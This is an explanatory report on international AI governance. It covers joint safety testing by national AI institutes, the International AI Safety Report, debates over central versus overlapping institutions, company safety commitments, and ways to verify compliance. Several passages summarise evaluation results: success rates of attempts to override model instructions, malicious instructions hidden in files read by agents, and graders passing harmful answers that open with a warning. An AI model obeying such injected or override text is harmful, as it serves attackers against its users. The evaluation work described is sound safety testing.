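| Grading | Software compared answers with a key | For languages, an AI grader, then people | For fraud and leaks, two AI graders and people; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |

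The United States was less prominent after the pilot. It helped analyse the hacking results in February 2025 but was not listed as a participant in the language tests or the July exercise. The July testers did use American code for one set of hacking tasks.

The February language tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

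In July the institutes tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. The tasks and models differed from those in the February tests, so these figures are only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

### One model, three scores

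The pilot shows most clearly how two countries can measure the same model and disagree. These are the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Tester | School maths, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

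The maths scores differed because the teams' software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. For example, if the right answer is 18 and a model writes "18 eggs, enough for 3 cakes", a program that records the last number will mark the answer wrong.

Singapore's correction cut the model's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the first test had made the model look more than two and a half times as error-prone as the second. A small gap remained between the British and American results. The American and Singaporean teams had first shown the model the same eight worked examples, so the gap may be due to Britain using a different set.

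The reading scores differed for another reason. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer belongs there) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the right answer is "Nile valley" and the model writes "fertile Nile valley", its precision is two-thirds, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and refined detailed instructions for this test, and scored more than nine points higher than the British team.

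The teams had measured what the model could do with different amounts of help, and none had made a mistake. If a law had required a score of at least 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

The score a government should use depends on what it wants to know. Basic instructions may be closer to what an ordinary customer types. For a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, the best score testers can get matters more, because a determined criminal will also try many instructions.

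### Translation can change the question

One February prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay translation used a word meaning "copy", which sounds more innocent and affected the response. Another prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help someone break copyright law. The Cantonese translation was correct, but Canada's team assessed the answers for immigrants living in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer described an offence.

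Reviewers also judged similar answers differently. One model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to reviewers' judgments.

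Some of those differences were large. In Japan's tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese but 26.3% in English, so an English test would have missed most of that weakness. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

### When an AI marks the answers

Testing in many languages produces more answers than people can read, so institutes increasingly use another model to grade them. Japan compared such a grader with human reviewers on 400 answers from each model tested.

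| | Unacceptable, according to people | Unacceptable, according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Second model | 30 (8%) | 11 (3%) |

The grader raised no false alarms in these tests, but it missed about half of the first model's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. It still ranked the models correctly, so a country using it to compare them would have chosen the safer one. But a country with a legal limit of 15% on bad answers would have wrongly approved the first model.

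Across languages, the grader's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Human reviewers weren't fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

For the July exercise, the organisers kept the AI graders' verdicts off the main marking sheet to reduce their influence on the human markers. The two AI graders disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. An agent's full record includes its reasoning, tool use and final answer, so graders have more to misjudge than in a chat.

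### An agent can fail safely

In the fraud and data-leak tests, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. It passed a harmless one by completing it safely or by asking for missing details. An agent that couldn't operate the tools failed the harmless task, even though it did no damage. Such breakdowns were common, so a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean the agent behaved dangerously in the other 77% of tasks.

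A model can also look safe because it lacks the skill to carry out a harmful request. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model passed more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's team found that this model was often less able to carry out malicious instructions in Farsi, including ones hidden in the files it read. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

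The hacking tests also had faults. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The scores may therefore understate what these models could do, although a more capable agent might have worked around the faults.

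The choice of test affected scores more than any setting the teams varied. With the standard instructions, the stronger model solved about 68% of the tasks in one collection and about 10% in a harder one. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), barely helped. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their key findings.

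### Agreeing on a method

The network's members turned some of these lessons into shared advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which followed the San Diego meeting, lists points of agreement such as stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable. Members had not agreed on how much to disclose about their tests, because full details of a dangerous test might help someone misuse the model.

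In July 2026 the institutes completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). NAAIMES is the abbreviation of their network's new name. The guide tells testers to record the model's version and every setting, keep full logs and check AI graders against people. It also tells them to refine their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, because the score could otherwise partly reflect tuning to the test questions. With 100 questions, a team might use 75 for tuning and 25 for the final score.

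The guide builds on American draft guidance, so the United States still influences the network's methods even though it doesn't lead the exercises. Institutes that follow the guide should be able to avoid mistakes like the one in Singapore's maths test, or at least find them sooner.

But the guide covers only tests that software can score. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, experiments on how much a model helps a person do a task, and the interpretation of results. A government deciding whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would need much of this omitted guidance.

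Agents are next on the network's agenda, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That account of the members' 2026 meeting in Seoul describes guidance and research but no fourth joint exercise, which leaves the July 2025 exercise as the latest. The models tested in that exercise are now well over a year old.

### The International AI Safety Report

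Governments also share science through the *International AI Safety Report*, which they commissioned at Bletchley. Its writers review published research and do not run their own tests. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the independent writers decide what the report says.

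The report recommends no particular policies, and a government that backs it supports this process without endorsing each finding or promising to act on any of them. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown. The AI report's writers can work faster and don't need to soften sentences to satisfy a government, but governments can ignore their findings more easily.

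The report has involved China, which is not in the testing network. Both China and the United States nominated advisers for the first full edition, in January 2025, but the United States did not back the second, in February 2026.

The UN's scientific panel has a more formal mandate, from the General Assembly. Bengio helps lead both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups.

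### What the institutes were free to test

The network presented its second set of test results in Paris in February 2025, the same week that the United States and Britain, which had both contributed to the tests, refused to sign the statement of the AI summit there. Technical work can evidently continue while governments disagree in public, perhaps because specialists can compare software without settling what their leaders should promise.

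This is encouraging, but the network's task has been politically easy. Its members are mostly American allies, and none had to reveal a national secret. Nearly all the models in the exercises had downloadable weights, so their developers could not block the tests by refusing access. The name of the one closed model, used in the July fraud and leak tests, was not published.

Some institutes get access to models before release. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, under voluntary arrangements with the company. The network itself cannot require developers to provide models.

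Its reports are also of limited use to buyers. The February report names the two models in its language tests but doesn't link them to their scores, and the July report names no models. A hospital in Nairobi could learn from them that safeguards may weaken in Kiswahili, but not which model to avoid.

The institutes also do not say what score is good enough. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to conclude from the results that a model is unsafe or fit for release. Even if Kenya's institute repeated the Kiswahili tests exactly as Singapore ran them and got the same numbers, the Kenyan government would still have to decide how many unacceptable answers to tolerate and what to do about a model that gave more.

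## Would one central institution work better than many overlapping ones?

No international body can decide for Kenya how many bad answers are too many, although more than a hundred institutions deal with AI in some way. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg mapped them in 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one field with no agreed hierarchy, so when two of them give a government conflicting advice, neither outranks the other.

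Some people prefer a single strong body. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and António Guterres soon backed the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a less tidy arrangement of several institutions for several functions.

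### How institutions come to overlap

The term "regime complex" comes from Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of a dispute over who owns plant genes. For centuries, people could generally take a few seeds from another country and breed from them. Once biotechnology made genes more valuable, seed and drug companies wanted patents on what they developed, and developing countries wanted a share of the profits from plants that grew on their land.

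In the dispute over rights to plant genetic resources, each side turned to the institution where it was strongest, a practice known as forum shopping. Developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which in 1983 declared all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, including varieties that companies had bred. The United States preferred the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could tie access to its market to patent protection. In the 1992 biodiversity convention, developing countries secured rules on sharing benefits that partly undercut the WTO's rules. Raustiala and Victor call deliberately creating such a conflict "strategic inconsistency", which forces the next round of negotiators to deal with the issue.

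The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, but trade ministries negotiated in one and environment ministries in the other, so the same governments supported rules that clashed. They took about a decade to work out a compromise for the most important crops. A new treaty put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool, and companies that profit from the pool pay into a conservation fund.

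Governments can also add to the choice of forums. In regime shifting, they move an issue into an institution that had not handled it before. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how rich countries resisted a UN development body's work on intellectual property by pushing the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO. In competitive regime creation, dissatisfied governments set up a rival institution. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is best understood as an example of competitive regime creation.

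A regime complex can form without anyone planning it. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, give three reasons why governments failed to build a single system for the climate. The problems were too varied for one set of rules, the gains from a comprehensive deal did not seem worth the concessions, and people who had invested in one arrangement resisted changing it. All three reasons apply to AI. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons would need different rules from an agreement on chatbots, and the OECD is unlikely to give up its AI work just because the UN has started its own.

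### What the mapping studies find

Counts of AI initiatives vary widely between sources. Tallberg and colleagues used a Council of Europe inventory that listed 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. They also cite an OECD database with more than 700 national initiatives. In the inventory, international organisations overtook national authorities in 2020. The inventory is better evidence of that trend than of the total number of initiatives.

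None of the studies finds a central regulator. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, describes a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and tracks AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, describes young, partly overlapping arrangements. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an earlier study by Lewin Schmitt, *Mapping global AI governance*, found that the new regime centred on the OECD. That is compatible with there being no central regulator, because the OECD can influence other institutions without having any power over them.

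Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the institutions were concentrated in Europe and had similar functions. This similarity matters more than the number of institutions. Financial regulation has more than 20 international standard-setting bodies, but one handles banks, another securities and another accounting, and the Financial Stability Board coordinates them. A government that dislikes the banking rules can't get more favourable ones from the accounting body. In AI, many bodies duplicate one another's work by issuing principles, but none sends inspectors to developers.

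Guey and colleagues compared 15 AI institutions and agreements by what they emphasise. They gave each up to one point for each of five themes and calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. Western-led bodies mostly had restricted membership and negative scores, while UN bodies were open to all and scored nearer the middle. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

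The formula leans slightly toward sovereignty, because a text that stressed all five themes equally would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored exactly +1, which may reflect balance rather than a preference for sovereignty. In June 2026, before WAICO had a founding agreement or a list of members, Guey and colleagues gave it only one point out of five for its organisational machinery.

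*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out a limit to mapping institutions as parts of one system. Commercial AI has overlapping institutions that work on shared problems, but rival military programmes do not. NATO and the Chinese armed forces are opponents, so mapping them this way would suggest cooperation that does not exist.

### The case for a central body

Cihon and colleagues find that political weight and efficiency favour centralisation, though they do not take a side overall. The WTO has so much authority over trade that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no comparable central institution, and they have sometimes undermined each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace the ozone-depleting chemicals it banned with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer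 but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree to phase them down.

Separate institutions also need separate meetings, reports and technical experts. If Kenya has four officials who understand AI and ten forums each need one, it has to skip six, while the United States can attend them all. A central body would let Kenya follow everything from one place. It would also make forum shopping harder, which would usually help weaker countries, since the United States has led most successful forum shifts.

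Forum shopping can break a deadlock, though. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN talks and got a ban through a separate treaty. Some opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. After the United States blocked it at the G7, they took the proposal to the OECD, and it became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

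### Slow, brittle and shallow

Large institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had begun negotiating an AI treaty when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and kept to Kyoto's pace, it would take effect in late 2033.

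A central institution can also fail to adapt when circumstances change. Lobbyists have only one body to influence, and if it fails, everything it oversees suffers. Cihon and colleagues add that an ineffective body may block better ones, because governments can claim that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Separate institutions are less likely to fail all at once, but lobbyists may still capture them, since a rich company can afford to lobby in every forum and a charity can't.

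The hardest trade-off is between strict rules and broad membership, because strict rules deter countries from joining. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

Whether to sacrifice strictness or broad participation depends on how countries' efforts combine. Suppose ten countries could each reduce a risk. Four would join a strict agreement and make reductions of 60 units each, while all ten would join a mild one and make reductions of 15 units each.

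| | Strict agreement, 4 members | Mild agreement, 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| Every effort adds up, as with online fraud | 240 | 150 |
| The weakest effort decides, as with dangerous model weights | 0 | 15 |

The strict club does more good against fraud than the mild agreement. For model weights, the club does nothing because six countries remain outside it, but the mild agreement may achieve too little to matter. A single body covering both problems would have to choose one approach or run two sets of rules.

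Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They rely on historical examples, which show what can happen but not how often it does. In the meantime, they suggest monitoring whether AI institutions contradict one another or coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps.

### Would a new body solve the right problem?

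Roberts and colleagues distinguish two kinds of obstacle to cooperation. First-order problems come from rivalry between states that have no government above them. Second-order problems come from the institutions themselves, which now have more members, deal with harder subjects, and have overlapping mandates and procedures that are difficult to reform.

A central body could reduce the overlap between institutions, but it would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, because both would bring the same suspicions to it. If they refused to give it power, it would add to the overlap. Roberts and colleagues therefore prefer to strengthen existing institutions by getting them to share information, agree on who does what and settle conflicts. Their first priority is a respected source of expert advice that all the institutions can use. In 2024 they suggested the OECD as a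 stopgap, with a mandate from the more representative G20, which has already delegated work on international tax to the OECD. The UN's scientific panel could now fill this role.

Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments stopped relying on one central agreement and encouraged action by cities, companies and smaller groups of countries. Some order emerged, and *Order out of Chaos* (2020) found that private rules for managing carbon were anchored in public ones. But global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2009. Keohane and Victor, who also favoured a regime complex, judged in 2010 that the existing one for climate ranked low on all six of their criteria: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clear rules, durability and consistency with science. Climate policy shows that a decentralised system can keep going through political deadlock,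 but not that it can solve the problem in time.

### Ostrom's case for many centres

The economist Elinor Ostrom made a more positive case for many centres of decision, which she called polycentric governance. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), she argued that a policy adopted only at global level is unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and companies. Smaller units can try different methods and compare the results, and people are more willing to make an effort if they can see others doing their part. Ostrom wanted information networks and monitoring at every level to link these units.

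Her confidence came from field studies of communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, for generations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the eight features that the lasting ones tended to share, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains several of them. International AI governance has some of these features:

| What lasting arrangements had | Does international AI governance have it? |
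|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | For hosted models, but not for published weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Largely, since countries write their own laws |
| A say for those whom the rules affect | Partly: all UN members can join the Dialogue, but it decides little |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Rarely: most testing and reporting is voluntary |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Only in national and EU law |
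| Ways to resolve conflicts | None between AI institutions |
| Freedom to organise | Mostly, though Washington puts pressure on some foreign rule-makers |
| Small units nested within larger ones | In the EU, but not worldwide |

Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, rejects the case for polycentric governance, in which many institutions overlap, because AI governance is strongest on local variety and weakest on monitoring, penalties and conflict resolution, the features that stop people from cheating. Floridi adds that fishers who share a bay meet constantly and can build trust, while AI negotiators meet only occasionally and have very unequal power.

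The argument for one central institution goes too far for problems such as AI fraud, where countries can try different methods and learn from one another's results. It is more convincing for dangerous model weights, because everyone's safety depends on the country that protects them least.

### More declarations, less influence

Floridi, a co-author of the paper by Roberts and colleagues, has since been more critical. He argues that each new declaration on AI carries less weight if nobody enforces the ones before it, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints money faster than the economy grows. Governments and companies learn that they can sign without changing much. The public may assume that somebody is in charge, and campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles instead of pressing for binding law.

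Floridi doesn't object to all soft law. Non-binding texts on data protection prepared the way for the GDPR. To tell useful preparation from a substitute for action, Floridi looks for four features:

- a date for reviewing or ending the text
- a timetable for turning it into binding law
- named parties with specific duties
- some monitoring or reporting

By this test, the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi summits were all substitutes. The OECD's principles partly pass, because its members review one another's policies and EU lawmakers drew on its work.

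One objection is that new regimes usually start out fragmented. Trade rules grew from scattered agreements into the WTO over almost half a century. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear explosions, and it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, was only three years ago. Floridi replies that AI is changing much faster than nuclear technology did, and that the powerful states and companies most able to bring order benefit most from the confusion.

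Floridi offers no data showing that later AI declarations had less influence than earlier ones. The comparison with false alarms comes from research on how people respond to warnings, and governments may respond differently. The four-part test also covers only the content of a text, so it misses what followed, such as the safety report and the testing network, though neither restrains a developer. Floridi says that evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would refute the argument. A treaty based on the Nordic appeal or Guterres's proposed framework would be a good example, but governments have not started negotiating one.

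### Which jobs need a single body?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" or a "CERN for AI" are modeled on institutions with very different functions, so they are easier to judge one function at a time.

| Function | Usual model | Is a single body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No |
| Technical standards | ISO and IEC | No, but everyone needs the same basic terms and formats |
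| Scientific assessment | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | One main panel helps, with independent checks |
| Emergency warnings | The World Health Organization | Yes, as a hub; countries can respond separately |
| Licensing dangerous models | The IAEA, or civil aviation | One limit and one checker, but not one licensing office |

For research, several teams can be better than one. If three laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A joint laboratory with their combined budgets would need a higher chance than that to be the better choice. It might have one if the work needed more computing power than any one of them could afford, which is the best argument for a CERN for AI. Otherwise, governments mainly need to ensure that the results are published.

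AI standards need to share a few basics, such as what counts as an incident and how to record a test, but local variety is useful beyond that. Companies can currently pick the standards that suit them because ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency all write them. These bodies could address this problem by dividing the work, without merging.

Scientific assessment benefits more from a single centre. With five rival panels, each government could quote the one it liked best. A universal panel gives negotiators a common starting point without needing power over anyone's laws. It can still be wrong, so independent reviews remain worthwhile. Roberts and colleagues caution that the IPCC built on decades of international scientific work that has no equivalent in AI.

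The need for one hub is clearest for incident warnings. Linking all 193 UN members directly to one another would take 18,528 channels, while linking them through a hub would take 193. In public health, each government has a contact point and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. An AI hub could work the same way and leave each country to repair its own systems. Rivals such as the United States and China would still want a direct line, in case the hub was slow or one of them distrusted it.

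Licensing is the most contentious function. Roberts and colleagues think an IAEA for AI would be unworkable because it would need unprecedented access to private companies, and because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. The second reason is a stronger objection to controlling all AI than to controlling the training of frontier models, which depends on scarce advanced chips.

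A licensing system wouldn't need a single world office either. In civil aviation, governments agree on minimum standards through a UN agency, national authorities license the airlines, and the agency audits the authorities. For AI, all countries would need the same limit on dangerous models to prevent regulatory arbitrage. Someone would also have to check the national licensing offices, which might favour domestic companies.

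Such a system could start with the few countries that have frontier developers. Floridi doubts that AI institutions will consolidate by themselves, but thinks even rivals could reach narrow agreements on catastrophic risks, since none of them wants a catastrophe.

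## Can international commitments on AI be made to hold?

A narrow agreement between rivals is worth signing only if they are likely to keep it. Scholars disagree about why states keep agreements, so they also disagree about whether negotiators should focus on clear wording and technical help or on inspections and penalties.

### Why states keep agreements

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states usually try to keep their promises. Officials have too little time to reassess the pros and cons of every treaty, so ministries follow the rules by default. States also help write the treaties they join, and officials generally feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes accept that nobody can prove their assumption with statistics. It is hard to say, for example, how far Iraq's respect for Turkey's border should offset its invasion of Kuwait.

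When states fail to meet treaty commitments, Chayes and Chayes usually attribute the failure to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty tries to change what private companies do. Any government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to write regulations, enforce them and get power companies to change how they work. An AI treaty would be more like the sulphur case, because companies build most of the models.

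Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may have a good compliance record because they choose treaties that ask for little. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make few mistakes, although the board has cut their rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it.

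In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. The punishment has to make a cheating country lose at least as much as it gained, which may be more or less than the harm it did to others.

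The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required real restraint, and several countries broke it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% over its announced size. The navies knew what their ships weighed, so clearer wording would not have prevented these violations. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they think the collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of this.

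A count of kept promises can't settle the argument for AI, because both theories predict a high one. Other evidence would be more useful:

| What to look at | If Chayes and Chayes are right | If Downs and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls short | Signers with few experts or unclear duties | Signers with the most to gain from cheating |
| What happens when a promise becomes expensive | Most signers still keep it | Signers weaken or abandon it |
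| What repairs a failure | Clearer terms, training and money | Penalties or lost access to markets |
| What signing changed | Conduct departs from earlier plans | Signers do what they already intended |

Even a deep commitment that every party keeps can fail to achieve its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the number of whales crashed anyway.

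### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company also promised that it would "not develop or deploy" a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

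The promise not to build is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows companies to change their approaches to any of the eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with that promise, if they publish their reasons.

Twelve of the twenty signers published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signers without a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signers.

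Some signers may not have written a document because their duties were unclear. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so these signers may have thought they had nothing to report. A lack of capacity is a poor explanation for companies as large as IBM and Samsung, which could easily have written a document.

The published frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had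 kept its commitments. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a group that promotes stricter risk management. They graded only the written frameworks and did not assess whether companies followed them.

Earlier promises had a mixed record too. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but about six months later three had not yet given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the Biden administration and found clear differences between the first seven signers and the nine that joined later.

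### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

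The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports, external reviews of those reports and a safety roadmap. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

This is the best evidence so far for Downs and colleagues. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework and plenty of experts, so vagueness and incapacity don't explain the change well. Keeping the promise had become a burden, and nobody would have punished the company's rivals for going ahead. Chayes and Chayes could reply that Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless think it broke its commitments. The Seoul text is weak in that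 it permits the revision as long as the company explains it.

California now enforces some of these promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A law that set minimum contents for the frameworks would reduce this problem.

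### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary but now have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before the standards are ready.

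Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so this part of the accord is clearer than most of the Seoul text. The commitment may still be shallow. A company that already has a safety team gives up little by promising one, and an auditor that depends on the company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The commitment will face a harder test if an auditor finds a fault that would delay a profitable model.

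The accord binds no foreign company, and other governments will learn from the audits only if someone shares the results. The US government has not made public its separate framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish it. Without the text, outsiders such as Kenyan officials and American voters cannot judge whether companies have met its terms.

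### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. For an AI treaty, inspectors could count chips, visit data centres, check the size of large training runs and confirm that developers had done the required tests.

Verification would probably start with declarations. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests what a developer could report about a planned training run, including its dates, the computing power it will use, the model's expected capabilities, and the location, owner and main energy source of the computers. A developer can lie about all of these, but the details can be checked against other evidence. If a company declares 20,000 chips that use about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the site should draw about 28 megawatts. If it draws 140, it could be running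 100,000 chips.

| Method | What it can show | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Planned training, chips and tests | Yes, but developers can lie or leave things out |
| Supply records | Who bought advanced chips | Partly; smuggling and resale leave gaps |
| Satellite images and energy records | Where large data centres are, and their rough size | Yes, but not what the chips are computing |
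| Inspections of sites | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Yes, but no AI treaty gives inspectors access |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and skipped tests | Yes, where they can speak safely |
| Repeating a developer's tests | Whether reported results are accurate | Yes, if testers can use the same model |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Technically possible; no treaty uses them |
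| Signed records from chips | Which program ran and how much training took place | Basic versions exist; checking a rival's frontier training is still research |

A location check relies on the speed of signals. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within five milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away.

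Proving what a chip has computed is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training to check that the results matched the saved fingerprints. This could expose a false account of the training, but only on chips that the inspectors knew about and whose hardware they trusted.

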